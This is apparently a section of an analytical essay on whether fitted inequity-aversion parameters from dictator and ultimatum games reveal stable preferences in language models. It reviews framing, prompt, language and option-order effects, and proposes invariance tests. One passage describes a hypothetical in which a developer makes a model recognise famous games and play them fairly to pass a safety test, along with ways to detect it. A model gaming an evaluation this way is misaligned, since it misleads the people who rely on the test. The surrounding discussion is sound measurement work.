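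Labels may matter less when nobody can react to the decision. *Framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game* reports that framing changed behavior only in the first game. One possible reason is that a label can change what a player expects the other to do, which matters in a prisoner's dilemma but not to someone dividing money alone. If so, a label that raises ultimatum offers may have changed the proposer's beliefs but not beta. The evidence on dictator games is mixed, though, because small differences between standard instructions have sometimes changed how much people give.

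### Sharing a loss

There is much more evidence on how people share a loss instead of a gain. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, combined 33 studies of this change. In a typical version, each player starts with 10 dollars and the pair must divide a loss of 10. If the proposer takes 2 dollars of the loss and leaves 8 to the responder, the proposer ends up with 8 dollars and the responder with 2. If the responder rejects this split, each player loses all 10. The final amounts are the same as for an 8/2 offer in the ordinary game.

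Sixteen experiments provide average acceptance thresholds for both versions, and the threshold was higher for losses in all 16. The table gives the alphas calculated from these averages. The data for the three countries come from one set of experiments by Buchan and colleagues (2005).

| Experiments | Threshold for gains (%) | Threshold for losses (%) | Alpha for gains | Alpha for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
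| China | 37.2 | 39.1 | 1.45 | 1.79 |
| Japan | 28.1 | 35.5 | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| United States | 44.4 | 50.4 | 3.96 | none |
| Average of all 16 | 29.5 | 35.7 | 0.72 | 1.25 |

The average threshold rises by only 6 percentage points, but the corresponding alpha rises by three-quarters. In the American experiment, responders demanded slightly more than half on average when sharing losses, which no value of alpha can produce.

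Cochard and Flage account for the difference by adding two numbers to the Fehr-Schmidt formula for losses. Theta multiplies the player's own loss, because people generally mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it. Rho multiplies both inequality penalties, because people may find an unequal loss more unfair than an unequal gain. The threshold, as a share of the sum, becomes

alpha / (theta / rho + 2 × alpha)

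Responders accept smaller offers when theta is high, because they lose everything they started with if they reject, and they demand larger offers when rho is high. Putting the resulting threshold into the usual formula gives alpha × rho / theta instead of alpha. The averages in the table therefore suggest that rho is about 1.75 times theta. Only this ratio can be estimated from the choices, not the size of either number.

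Dividers in dictator games also left the other person more when sharing losses, by 0.18 standard deviations. For ultimatum proposers, the difference was 0.13 and just missed statistical significance. It became significant once Cochard and Flage adjusted for experiments that paid participants weeks in advance only in the loss version.

The way researchers questioned responders may matter even more than the wording. In a regression on the loss games, the predicted threshold is 29% (an alpha of 0.70) when responders react to individual offers and 43% (an alpha of 2.85) when they answer by the strategy method. An earlier survey by Brandts and Charness found the opposite tendency. All seven experiments without the strategy method took place in China, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

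People's alpha therefore also depends on how the game is described. If a language model's alpha rose from 0.7 to 1.3 when a prompt described losses, that change would be about as large as the one seen in people.

### Dividers and advisers

Cook and colleagues tested the effect of wording on ten open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. In their dictator game, where a rejection costs the divider nothing, the size of the pot made no meaningful difference, but several models reacted strongly to the perspective of the prompt. There were three versions:

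- In the first-person version, the pot "must be divided between us" and the model offers a share to the user.
- In the player version, Player A and Player B are playing "a bargaining game" and the model is Player A.
- In the adviser version, the model helps Player A choose, and the prompt adds that Player A wants as many points as possible.

The regressions imply these average offers, as a percentage of the pot, when the prompt does not ask for an explanation:

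| Model | Adviser | First person | Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8 | 15.9 | 43.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7 | 29.2 | 51.2 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |

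The adviser version changes the perspective and also states a goal, which is to get Player A the most points. Anyone with that goal should recommend an offer of zero, whatever they think about inequality. So when Llama 4 Scout's offer fell from 46% to 1%, the lower offer was a correct answer to a different question. The recommendations from OLMo 2 and Phi 4 to give away more than half are stranger, because that would be poor advice even in an ordinary ultimatum game, where an equal split is normally safe.

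The difference between the first-person and player versions is harder to dismiss, because the model divides the same pot on its own behalf in both. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 16% to the user in the first-person version and 44% to a stranger in the player version. But only the player version calls the situation a bargaining game, so we can't tell whether the recipient or the description mattered. If helpfulness towards the user were the main influence, the user should have received the larger offer.

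As a check, Cook and colleagues ran another game, in which Player B sees the two shares and picks one. Even a selfish Player A should then divide the pot equally, and the eight models tested all stayed fairly close to an equal split. A model that habitually answered "half" would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a model understood the rules. Gemma 3 was the only model to divide the pot roughly equally in this game and keep everything in the dictator game under every prompt.

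Even Gemma 3 seems to have confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game. It explained one offer with "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", although a rejection would have cost it no money. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, correctly wrote that it would keep the whole pot after a rejection, but still offered 45% to give both sides a reason to accept.

### From a shared pot to a currency trade

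Cook and colleagues then kept the arithmetic of the dictator game but changed the story. In one prompt, a trader holds foreign currency worth 100,000 dollars and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer accepts a 30% discount, the trader receives 70,000 dollars and the buyer gains 30,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells the currency at its full market value. Other prompts describe selling leftover Japanese yen to a friend or acquaintance, or a landlord reducing a tenant's rent.

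Offers generally moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models collapsed to zero in the currency versions. Cook and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent fairness is "fragile". Their appendix shows a less uniform pattern in five other models. The table gives the fitted discounts without a request for an explanation, next to the same models' dictator offers as advisers:

| Model | Dictator game, as adviser (%) | Sale of yen (%) | Rent reduction, two versions (%) |
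|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 and 12 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 39 | 22 and 6 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 53 | 16 and 6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 16 | 23 and 23 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 13 | 26 and 28 |

Phi 4 recommended selling the yen at about half price, much as it had recommended giving away half the pot. Gemma 3 became more generous when the prompt was about rent. Cook and colleagues suggest that offers fall as the social distance between the parties grows, but it made no significant difference whether the yen went to a best friend or an acquaintance.

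The new stories are equivalent to the dictator game only if the players compare what each gains from the deal. The trader already owns the currency, and selling it at the market price takes nothing away from the buyer. Someone with a beta of 0.9 might split found money equally and still see no reason to sell their own savings at half price. An institutional buyer may also be far richer than the trader, who would then not be better off than the buyer in any ordinary sense. One of the rent prompts requires the model to predict someone else's behavior, namely how large a reduction the user's landlord will offer.

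So if beta falls towards zero in these prompts, a beta from a dictator game poorly predicts the prices that the same model will recommend in a market, but the model's dislike of inequality isn't necessarily unstable.

The Llama 4 results have another possible explanation. The currency prompts ask what the user or the trader "should" choose, so they resemble the adviser version of the dictator game more than the other two versions. Both Llama 4 models already offered less than 2% as advisers, so the market story could hardly lower their offers further.

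Memory may also affect the offers. After reading the models' explanations, Cook and colleagues thought that the new stories worked partly by steering the models away from what they knew about research on dictator and ultimatum games. An unfamiliar story about a windfall could test this, such as one in which two strangers find a banknote in the street and one of them decides how to share it. If the model still offered half, the market setting would better explain the low offers in the currency prompts. If its offer dropped, the familiar wording of the dictator game probably mattered.

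### The prompt behind the estimates

Cook and colleagues report a single alpha, beta and error parameter for each model, although the offers depended on the prompt. These parameters assign a probability to every possible offer, so we can calculate the average offer they predict and see which prompt it matches. For Mistral Small 3.1, the predicted average is 43%, which is almost exactly what the model offered as Player A and far from its offers in the first person or as an adviser. The parameters for Mistral Small 3.2 and the three Phi 4 models also best match the offers those models made as Player A.

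Another prompt would have given Mistral Small 3.1 a very different beta. The published parameters imply a beta of at least 0.70, even allowing for the one parameter that fixed-sum choices leave undetermined. But when the prompt was in the first person, Mistral offered only 16% on average. In a random-utility model, this requires a beta below 0.5, because a divider with a beta of exactly 0.5 is equally likely to choose any offer from nothing to half, and so offers at least 25% on average.

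The paper states no assumption that would fix the undetermined parameter. Yet the error parameters of all nine models lie between 0.25 and 0.38 of the pot, mostly with small standard errors. Since the choices can't have produced this agreement, it may come from the starting values or stopping rule of the fitting software. Cook and colleagues cite the small error parameters as a sign that the Fehr-Schmidt model explains the choices well, but the choices don't determine how large the error is.

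Like the models' estimates, the human benchmarks appear as logarithms with the letters for envy and guilt swapped. With both changes undone, they are 0.49 for alpha and 0.42 for beta. Cook and colleagues attribute them to Nunnari and Pozzi, whose averages are 0.467 and 0.331. Only the alphas are close, and swapping the letters again would make the match worse.

This discrepancy doesn't change the direction of the result, because the minimum betas for most of the models are well above either human figure. Comparing offers in the same type of game avoids the parameters. People give away about 28% on average in ordinary dictator games, according to a meta-analysis that Cochard and Flage cite. Eight of the ten language models gave between 44% and 54% as Player A. In the first person, however, Mistral Small 3.1 gave less than people do.

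Cook and colleagues also gave the models short biographies of 60 fictional Americans. Differences between the biographies explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% for any other model in that test. Moving the biography between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average offer by more than 18 percentage points. The place of a biography in the prompt has no bearing on what would be fair, so this is clearer evidence than the currency trade that a model's offers can depend on something other than fairness.

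The researchers also changed the offers without rewording the game. They compared a model's internal activity when a prompt called it "a rationally optimizing agent" and when it called it "a fair and equitable agent". Adding a multiple of the difference to the model's activity during the dictator game, or subtracting it, moved the offers towards zero or towards half. The prompts had described the currency trade, so the models seem to use some of the same internal representation of fairness and self-interest for both stories, even though they usually answer them differently.

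### System prompts and small changes

Consumer chatbots normally run with a system prompt that the user doesn't see. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight system prompts in a dictator game with eight language models released between 2023 and 2025. One prompt was empty, three were very short, and four came from the developers' own products: DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The study used ten neutral versions of the game, each asked ten times, to reduce the influence of any particular wording.

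The short system prompts made little difference to most models. The long one from DeepSeek made several models noticeably more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and the one from Grok had a similar effect on those two. The system prompt from Claude caused no significant change. The paper inconsistently lists Llama 3 both among the models that became more generous and among those that did not change significantly.

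The long prompts were not about dividing money. An estimate of beta from a model with an empty system prompt may therefore not apply to a chatbot built on the same model. It is debatable which is more natural to test.

Most answers centred on an equal split. When models departed from it, they tended to give away more than half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini and Llama 3 often gave away most of the money. The other player cannot reject the division, so the Fehr-Schmidt model can explain such a gift only with an alpha below −0.5, which would mean that the divider likes having less than the other player.

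Einwiller and colleagues also varied the sum and the unit. Replacing dollars with litres of water or kilograms of rice could reasonably affect the split, but writing "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" should not. Gemini was nevertheless far more generous with the abbreviation. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split in every version, but this consistency may simply reflect a habit of answering "half".

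Each model also converted its own free-form answers into amounts. A model that misread the rules could therefore repeat the mistake in the conversion, and some of the variation may have arisen at that stage.

### Bargaining in another language

Changing the language need not change the payoffs either. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, had four older OpenAI and Anthropic models bargain with one another in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi. The rules stayed in English, and a one-line instruction told the models to speak and bargain only in the chosen language. Each language had 360 ultimatum games, with these results:

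| Language | Average first offer (out of 100) | Acceptance rate (%) | Average payoffs (proposer / responder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1 | 62.1 / 36.3 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4 | 58.6 / 35.3 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3 | 59.4 / 37.0 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 / 33.4 |

The lower acceptance rates in Gujarati and Punjabi were statistically significant, as were the lower offers in Punjabi. Sinha and colleagues then repeated the ultimatum games with three other wordings of the language instruction, one of them written in the target language. Punjabi still had the lowest first offers and English the highest acceptance rate, so the wording of the instruction is unlikely to have caused these differences.

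In Gujarati, responders accepted less often than in English, even though the average first offer was the same. This may reflect a higher alpha, or responders may have received more low offers, since offers varied more in Gujarati. The data don't allow the difference in acceptance to be converted into a difference in alpha.

The models could also keep negotiating after a rejection, so rejecting an offer had a different meaning than in a single-round game. In English, the average payoffs add up to 98 out of 100 even though the acceptance rate was 93%, so some rejected proposals seem to have led to a later agreement. A selfish responder who expects a better offer has good reason to reject the current one. To compare alphas between languages, researchers would need single-round games with the same list of offers in each language.

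### The order of the options

The most recent test of this kind, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026), uses a different measure of concern for others. It gave eight language models a standard psychological task with six questions, each listing nine ways to allocate points between oneself and another person. In one question, the options run from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other to 85 points each. A formula converts the six answers into an angle, which is larger for people who give more weight to others. Angles between about 22 and 57 degrees count as cooperative, and those just below as individualistic.

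The questions differ in how much a player must give up for equality, so the angle contains some information about beta. A Fehr-Schmidt player with a beta between 0 and 0.25 would score 8 degrees. One with a beta above 0.5 would score 35 or 37 degrees, depending on alpha. These are the three most common scores among the people in the human comparison data. The boundary at 22 degrees corresponds to a beta of roughly 0.3.

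Saponara and colleagues used two types of prompt. The model was either a participant choosing the option it preferred or an expert predicting what a participant would prefer. Most models scored slightly higher as experts. GPT-5.4's score changed much more. With the options in their standard order, it was self-interested as a participant and prosocial as an expert. The two scores are consistent, since a selfish player can correctly predict that others are generous. A researcher who used only the expert prompt might mistake GPT-5.4's beliefs about people for its own preferences.

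Reversing the order of the nine options is a stricter test, because it leaves every allocation unchanged. The models' average score fell, with Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano scoring lower and GPT-5.4 scoring higher. A tendency to choose options near the top of the list could explain a fall. A model that always picked the first option would score 30 degrees with the list as the paper prints it and 15 with the list reversed. A tendency to pick options near the end would have the opposite effect. Even random answers would average about 23 degrees, just inside the cooperative range.

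The same models were much less sensitive to the type of prompt in the centipede game, where two players take turns either to stop and keep 75% of a growing pot or to pass the decision to the other player. How they played depended more on the model than on whether the prompt asked for a choice or a prediction. GPT-5.1 was the most cooperative, and GPT-5.4 stopped the game by the third turn. On average, the models' scores on the points task did not predict how they played.

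However, a model may give stable answers without understanding the game. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B stopped almost every time at most decision points in the centipede game, whichever prompt they received. Yet both models, like GPT-5.4 Mini, passed a comprehension test on the game less than 23% of the time.

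## From a fitted parameter to a claim about values

Lu and colleagues estimated a beta of 0.61 for GPT-4o, more than twice the human figure from the same games. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4o cares about the people it plays with. That conclusion needs five premises:

- Stability: the model ranks outcomes in a way that stays the same when irrelevant details change.
- Payoffs: the ranking depends on what both players receive.
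- Form: the Fehr-Schmidt formula describes how it depends on them.
- Identification: the choices in the task are enough to determine alpha and beta.
- Prediction: the parameters predict what the model does elsewhere.

Fitting software returns an alpha and a beta whether or not these premises are true, so each of them needs its own test.

### Stable choices

Changes of wording, order and language often change a model's choices, but people's choices also change with wording. In one experiment that Capraro and colleagues review, responders turned down ultimatum offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". People would therefore also fail a test for a stable ranking that required estimates never to change. A more useful test is whether a model's estimates vary less between wordings than they differ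 from those of other models.

An invariance test can answer this. The researcher writes several prompts that differ only in ways that should not affect a fair division, such as paraphrases or a different order of options. Stories about earned money or a sale don't qualify, because they can change what counts as fair. Each model then answers every prompt, and the researcher fits a separate alpha for each combination of model and wording. Two variances summarise the results:

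- W is the variance of a model's alphas across wordings, averaged over the models.
- M is the variance of the models' average alphas.

Even identical models would have slightly different averages, because each average comes from only a few wordings. With k wordings, this alone would make M about W / k. The ratio k × M / W is therefore close to 1 if the models differ no more than the wordings would lead us to expect, and much larger if they really differ. The variances also give the correlation to expect between the models' alphas under one wording and their alphas under another:

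(M − W / k) / (M − W / k + W)

The numbers in this example are invented. Three models each answer three wordings, and the table lists the alphas in two imaginary experiments:

| Model | Experiment 1, wordings 1 / 2 / 3 | Experiment 2, wordings 1 / 2 / 3 | Average in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 / 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.50 |
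| C | 0.60 / 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.70 |

The averages are the same in both experiments, so M is 0.04 in each. In experiment 1, W is 0.01, the ratio is 12 and the expected correlation is 0.79. In experiment 2, W is 0.09, the ratio is 1.3 and the expected correlation is 0.10. A paper that reported only the averages would give the same ranking, A, B, C, for both experiments, although each wording in experiment 2 produces a different ranking.

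A conventional significance test of whether one alpha per model fits as well as three would be less helpful, because researchers can collect so many answers from a language model that even a trivial difference becomes significant. They still need enough answers for each alpha, because estimation error also adds to W.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, provide suitable data, though on risk rather than inequality. They asked 12 language models to choose between two investment portfolios, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B".

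A language model gives every possible next word or letter a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this step has the same mathematical form as a logistic random-utility model. At a temperature of 1, the score for A minus the score for B is the log-odds of choosing A over B. For seven open-weight models, they read the scores directly, so one run gave them the log-odds, which other researchers have to estimate from many repeated answers. The scores were not available for the five commercial models, so Buchanan and Foster estimated those models' preferences from sampled choices.

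The same method would suit a responder that answers only "accept" or "reject". It would give the log-odds of acceptance at every offer, even for a model whose answers never vary. But a one-word answer leaves no room for reasoning, so the method would measure a default that may change when the model reasons before answering.

The portfolio choices were orderly in many ways. Every model was averse to risk and favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Models that preferred A to B and B to C almost always preferred A to C. The least consistent, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so 86% of the time.

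Presentation still affected the models' choices. When the two portfolios were identical, several models almost always picked the same letter. When the portfolios differed but were about equally attractive, the open-weight models chose the same position before and after a swap in 42% of cases. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other.

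Buchanan and Foster repeated the task with the seven open-weight models in three wordings, correcting for position each time. The table gives the risk parameter, multiplied by 1,000. Higher values mean a stronger dislike of risk.

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
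| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The invariance test gives a ratio of 1.0 for these figures, which is what we would expect if the models did not differ at all. Llama 3.1 8B is the least risk-averse of the seven in the compact list and the most risk-averse with neutral synonyms. Most of the instability comes from this model and Ministral 3. Without them, the ratio is 6.8 and the expected correlation is 0.66, but excluding the two worst cases after seeing the results makes the rest look better than they should. Some models may have preferences stable enough to compare, but a researcher who used only the original wording could not have known which ones.

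### Payoffs, habits and approval

A model that answers "half" to every question is perfectly stable, but its answers need not depend on anyone's payoff. Language models also receive no money from their choices. This alone is not a serious problem for the fit, because a utility function only represents a pattern of choices. If a model regularly gives up a small payoff to close a large gap, and stops when it would have to give up too much, the formula describes its choices whether or not the dollars exist. But other processes can produce many of the same choices.

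A model may recognise a famous game and reproduce the usual result from memory. Chen and colleagues discuss a deliberate version of this, in which a company adds software that recognises well-known games and plays them "fairly" to pass a safety test. They propose drawing the payoffs and descriptions from so many combinations that nobody could prepare for them all. They also point out that fair play can be detected if it ignores the payoffs.

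Detecting it, though, requires payoffs that cross the point where the fitted player should switch choices, and the payoffs in GPT-4o's prisoner's dilemmas never did.

When a model makes a choice, it may also be predicting what a person would do. Researchers can ask it, in separate conversations, what it would choose and what most people would choose. If the answers differ, as GPT-5.4's did in the points task, the model at least distinguishes the two questions. Matching answers are ambiguous, because a model could have the same preferences it attributes to people.

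Finally, a model may give the answer that people approve of. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, set out a simple utility function for players who follow social norms. For a dictator game, it can be written as

U = own payoff − c × (approved gift − actual gift)²

The penalty applies only to gifts below the approved amount, and c measures how much the player minds falling short of it. Suppose the divider has 10 dollars, the approved gift is 5 and c is 0.5. Giving 4 dollars has a utility of 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, while giving 3 or 5 has a utility of 5. The player therefore gives 4 dollars, even though the formula doesn't include the recipient's payoff. A Fehr-Schmidt player who makes no errors would give an intermediate amount like this only with a beta of exactly 0.5.

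To test whether a model dislikes inequality or chooses splits that are considered appropriate, researchers could have people or the model itself rate how appropriate each split is in several versions of a game. They could then check whether the model's choices follow the ratings or the payoff gaps when the most appropriate split is not the most equal one. A sale is a promising version to test, because custom often allows the seller to keep most of the gain. Following custom could explain why some models that shared a pot equally offered almost nothing in a currency trade with the same arithmetic.

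Doing what people approve of is arguably also a value, and perhaps a better one for an assistant than a dislike of unequal payoffs. But if a model acts on that value, beta doesn't measure it, because beta would be high where custom requires equal shares and low where it doesn't, even though the model's values hadn't changed.

### Acting for a user

When a model divides money on behalf of a user and the user's share counts as the model's "own payoff", a high beta could reflect the model's own preference for equal shares. It could also reflect the model's estimate of how much this user dislikes getting more than the other person, or its view of how an agent should behave.

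Stating the user's wishes would help separate them from the model's own views. In a game where the other side can't reject the offer, the model could divide money once for a user who wants a fair split and once for a user who wants as much as possible. If the offers follow the instructions, the fitted beta mostly describes what the user wants. If the model still gives away half when the user wants as much as possible, it is acting on some view of its own or has misunderstood the game.

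Niszczota and Antoniou studied what people expect of a language model that divides money on someone's behalf. In September 2025, they asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate all 11 whole-pound splits of £10 in a dictator game, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half read that a person had left the decision to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer.

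An equal split received the highest average rating in both groups. But for every gift from 0 to 7 pounds, people rated the split as less appropriate when a model made it than when a person did. The difference was largest for a gift of 4 pounds, at 0.21 points, and almost as large for an equal split, at 0.20. People seem to object partly to the delegation itself, since they rated even an equal split lower when it came from a model. The proportion who gave their highest rating to handing over all 10 pounds was nearly twice as large for models as for people.

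A model that simply met these expectations would always split equally and appear to have a beta above 0.5. However, the ratings do not establish what the user wants, because participants earned a bonus for judging what others would approve of. A user might privately prefer the model to keep more.

In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. The ratings did not differ significantly when a model rejected the offer for someone, so people apparently don't mind a model punishing a low offer on their behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou also conclude that it is more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than from a person, but the difference was significant only for offers of more than half, where alpha plays no part. For low offers, the ratings were about the same whether a model or a person had made the offer.

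### Inequality, intentions and the total payoff

Even if a model's choices are stable and depend on payoffs, the Fehr-Schmidt formula could describe them badly, as it sometimes does for people. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) used ultimatum games in which the proposer chose between keeping 8 and giving the responder 2, and an alternative split that varied between games. An 8/2 offer may look greedy if the proposer could have chosen 5/5, and almost kind if the only alternative was to keep all 10.

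In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the proposer's alternative does not affect the responder's decision. Accepting an 8/2 split always has a utility of 2 − 6 × alpha, so a responder with an alpha below 0.33 accepts and one with a higher alpha rejects. But Falk and colleagues, who included Fehr, found that people rejected the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. They concluded that a formula based only on final payoffs cannot fully capture retaliation.

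Generosity can also depend on options that people don't use. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by John List in which dividers had 10 dollars, recipients had 5, and the dividers could give up to 5 dollars. About 70% gave something, most commonly 2.50 dollars, which leaves both players with 7.50. When the dividers could also take a dollar from the recipient, the most common choice became giving nothing. Only 20% took the dollar, so the new option also changed the choices of many people who didn't use it.

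Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, objected more broadly that we can't tell from ultimatum game rejections whether people dislike inequality or want revenge. The responder can hurt the proposer only after an offer that gives a reason to retaliate, and only in a way that narrows the gap between their payoffs. To separate such motives, Charness and Rabin designed 29 games, in which 467 people made 1,697 decisions.

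They described the choices with a more flexible formula. Each player puts one weight on the other's payoff when ahead and another when behind, and the remaining weight on their own payoff. In Fehr-Schmidt notation, the weight when ahead is beta and the weight when behind is minus alpha. Their formula allows alpha to be negative, so a player who is behind may still want the other to have more. It also includes a retaliation term, r, which lowers both weights if the other player has misbehaved.

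If responders regard every offer below half as misbehaviour, the alpha that researchers calculate from their rejections is really

alpha + r

A responder with no envy and an r of 0.5 rejects every offer below 25% of the sum, and so does a responder with an alpha of 0.5 who never retaliates. The two would act differently if the offer came from a roll of dice.

Charness and Rabin found little sign of unprovoked envy. People who were behind put a weight close to zero on the other player's payoff unless that player had acted selfishly. Few gave up money to reduce inequality by making someone else poorer, and only a minority chose to make the other person poorer even when it was free. About half were willing to increase inequality at a small cost to themselves if this raised the total payoff. Participants became significantly more willing to harm the other player after that player had acted selfishly.

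These results don't refute inequity aversion, since a concern for total payoff cannot explain rejected ultimatum offers. Charness and Rabin also note that Fehr and Schmidt's explanations require only about 40% of people to dislike inequality.

An easy first test would be to have a language model choose between 5 dollars for each player and 5 for itself with 8 for the other player. A player with a positive alpha takes the equal option, while one who cares about the total takes the unequal one. The test would be useful for the many models that accept very low ultimatum offers, because the usual fit cannot distinguish an alpha of zero from a negative one.

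The small ultimatum games are harder to adapt. If a model rejected 8/2 more often when the alternative was 5/5, it might be responding to the proposer's intention or just to the extra numbers in the prompt. The portfolio task showed that an irrelevant third option can shift a model's choices even when no one's intentions are involved. As a control, the prompt could mention the same alternative but say that the proposer was not allowed to choose it. If the rejection rate changed just as much, the model would be reacting to the numbers and not to the proposer's choice.

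### Recovering known parameters

Ultimatum offers cannot determine beta, and splits of a fixed sum determine only combinations of the parameters. Researchers can test any other design by simulating a player with a known alpha, beta and amount of noise, then checking whether the fit recovers those values. This takes little compute and would reveal an unsuitable task before anyone ran a language model.

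In a more demanding check, Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have particular risk parameters and then estimated those parameters from new portfolio choices. The targets were 0.0001 and 0.0045, and the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The method can evidently recover a model's parameter when the model chooses according to the formula.

Lu and colleagues had less success with the two copies of GPT-4o they trained, whose fitted betas stayed well above the intended zero. The copies may not have learned the intended preferences, or the fit may have failed to recover them. Buchanan and Foster also had an easier task, since they trained and tested their models on the same kind of question.

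### From one-off tests to games

Even a well-identified beta from a list of dictator choices may be a poor guide to what a model does in a negotiation. In the October 2026 study by Abels and colleagues, preferences fitted to 15 choice tests, ten of them established ones, did not consistently predict behaviour in three social dilemmas. Many of the tests ask for one-off allocations of money between two people, much like the modified dictator game.

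Without a persona in the prompt, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games. The estimated weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

These weights can be translated into alpha and beta. Let a be the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's payoff, and e the penalty for each dollar of inequality relative to that total weight. Then

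beta = a + e and alpha = e − a

The tests give an a of about 0.5 and an e of about zero, which imply a beta near 0.5 and an alpha near −0.5. These values describe a player who cares only about the total payoff and would give up a dollar whenever the partner gained more than a dollar. In the games, both parameters are close to zero, which describes a selfish player.

The games lasted up to five rounds, so poor planning might explain some of the difference. But even in the final round, with nothing left to plan, all three models earned more for themselves in every game than the fit to the tests predicted. Mistaken expectations are also an unlikely explanation, because the prompt included the fixed rule that the partner followed.

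The models' behaviour in the games did follow a pattern, however. Abels and colleagues gave each model 23 personas with defined priorities, such as valuing only equality or only the environment. The preferences they inferred from the games correlated strongly with these instructions, at 0.87 to 0.92. Estimates from one game also correlated with those from another about as strongly as the instructions did, and sometimes more strongly. Some part of a model's behaviour therefore carries over between games, even if the 15 tests measure it badly.

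Among the exceptions, personas that cared only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but 0.42 in one about a shared resource. The study included no ultimatum game and used only one wording for each game and persona, so it is unclear whether its estimates would pass an invariance test.

A similar study of inequity aversion could estimate alpha from rejections and beta from a modified dictator game, then use both to predict a model's choices in a game it had not yet played. It should compare these predictions with those of simple rules such as "always split equally" and "always take the most money". If a simple rule predicts the new choices just as well, the fitted parameters do not improve on it.

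### A summary without a motive

Many economists would say that a parameter can usefully summarise many choices in one number, as an average does, without describing a motive. Abels and colleagues take this view of their own choice rule, which they say can fit a model's behaviour even if the model never calculates the value of an action. Charness and Rabin likewise allow that a formula based only on payoffs can serve as a "simple proxy" for preferences that include retaliation.

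This defence makes some of the premises less important. If a model shares equally because people approve of equal sharing, reading a beta of 0.6 as inequity aversion gets the reason wrong, but the estimate may still correctly predict that the model will split equally in similar tasks. Stability and prediction, however, become essential, because a summary that fails to predict the next set of choices has no other use. Chen and colleagues accept this standard, writing that "one can summarize any set of choices with a low-dimensional model" and that a profile is useful only if it predicts more than the games used to estimate it.

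As evidence that this is possible, they point to the version of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained on Kantian choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on part of a test for social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97. It made up facts as often as before. In a simulated market, it resisted the stable high prices that the selfish version settled on.

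These changes are striking for a few hundred training examples about a simple game, but they show the effects of the training, not that beta predicts resistance to jailbreaks. To show that, researchers would need to measure both in many models and find that they vary together.

Using beta only as a summary also limits what anyone can conclude from it. Two models might both have a beta of 0.6 in a dictator game, one because it dislikes unequal payoffs and the other because it follows custom. If they set prices in a market where custom favours the seller, the model that dislikes inequality would charge less. Chen and colleagues therefore propose certifying a model only for a particular version, system prompt, set of tools and area of use, and retesting it whenever one of these changes.
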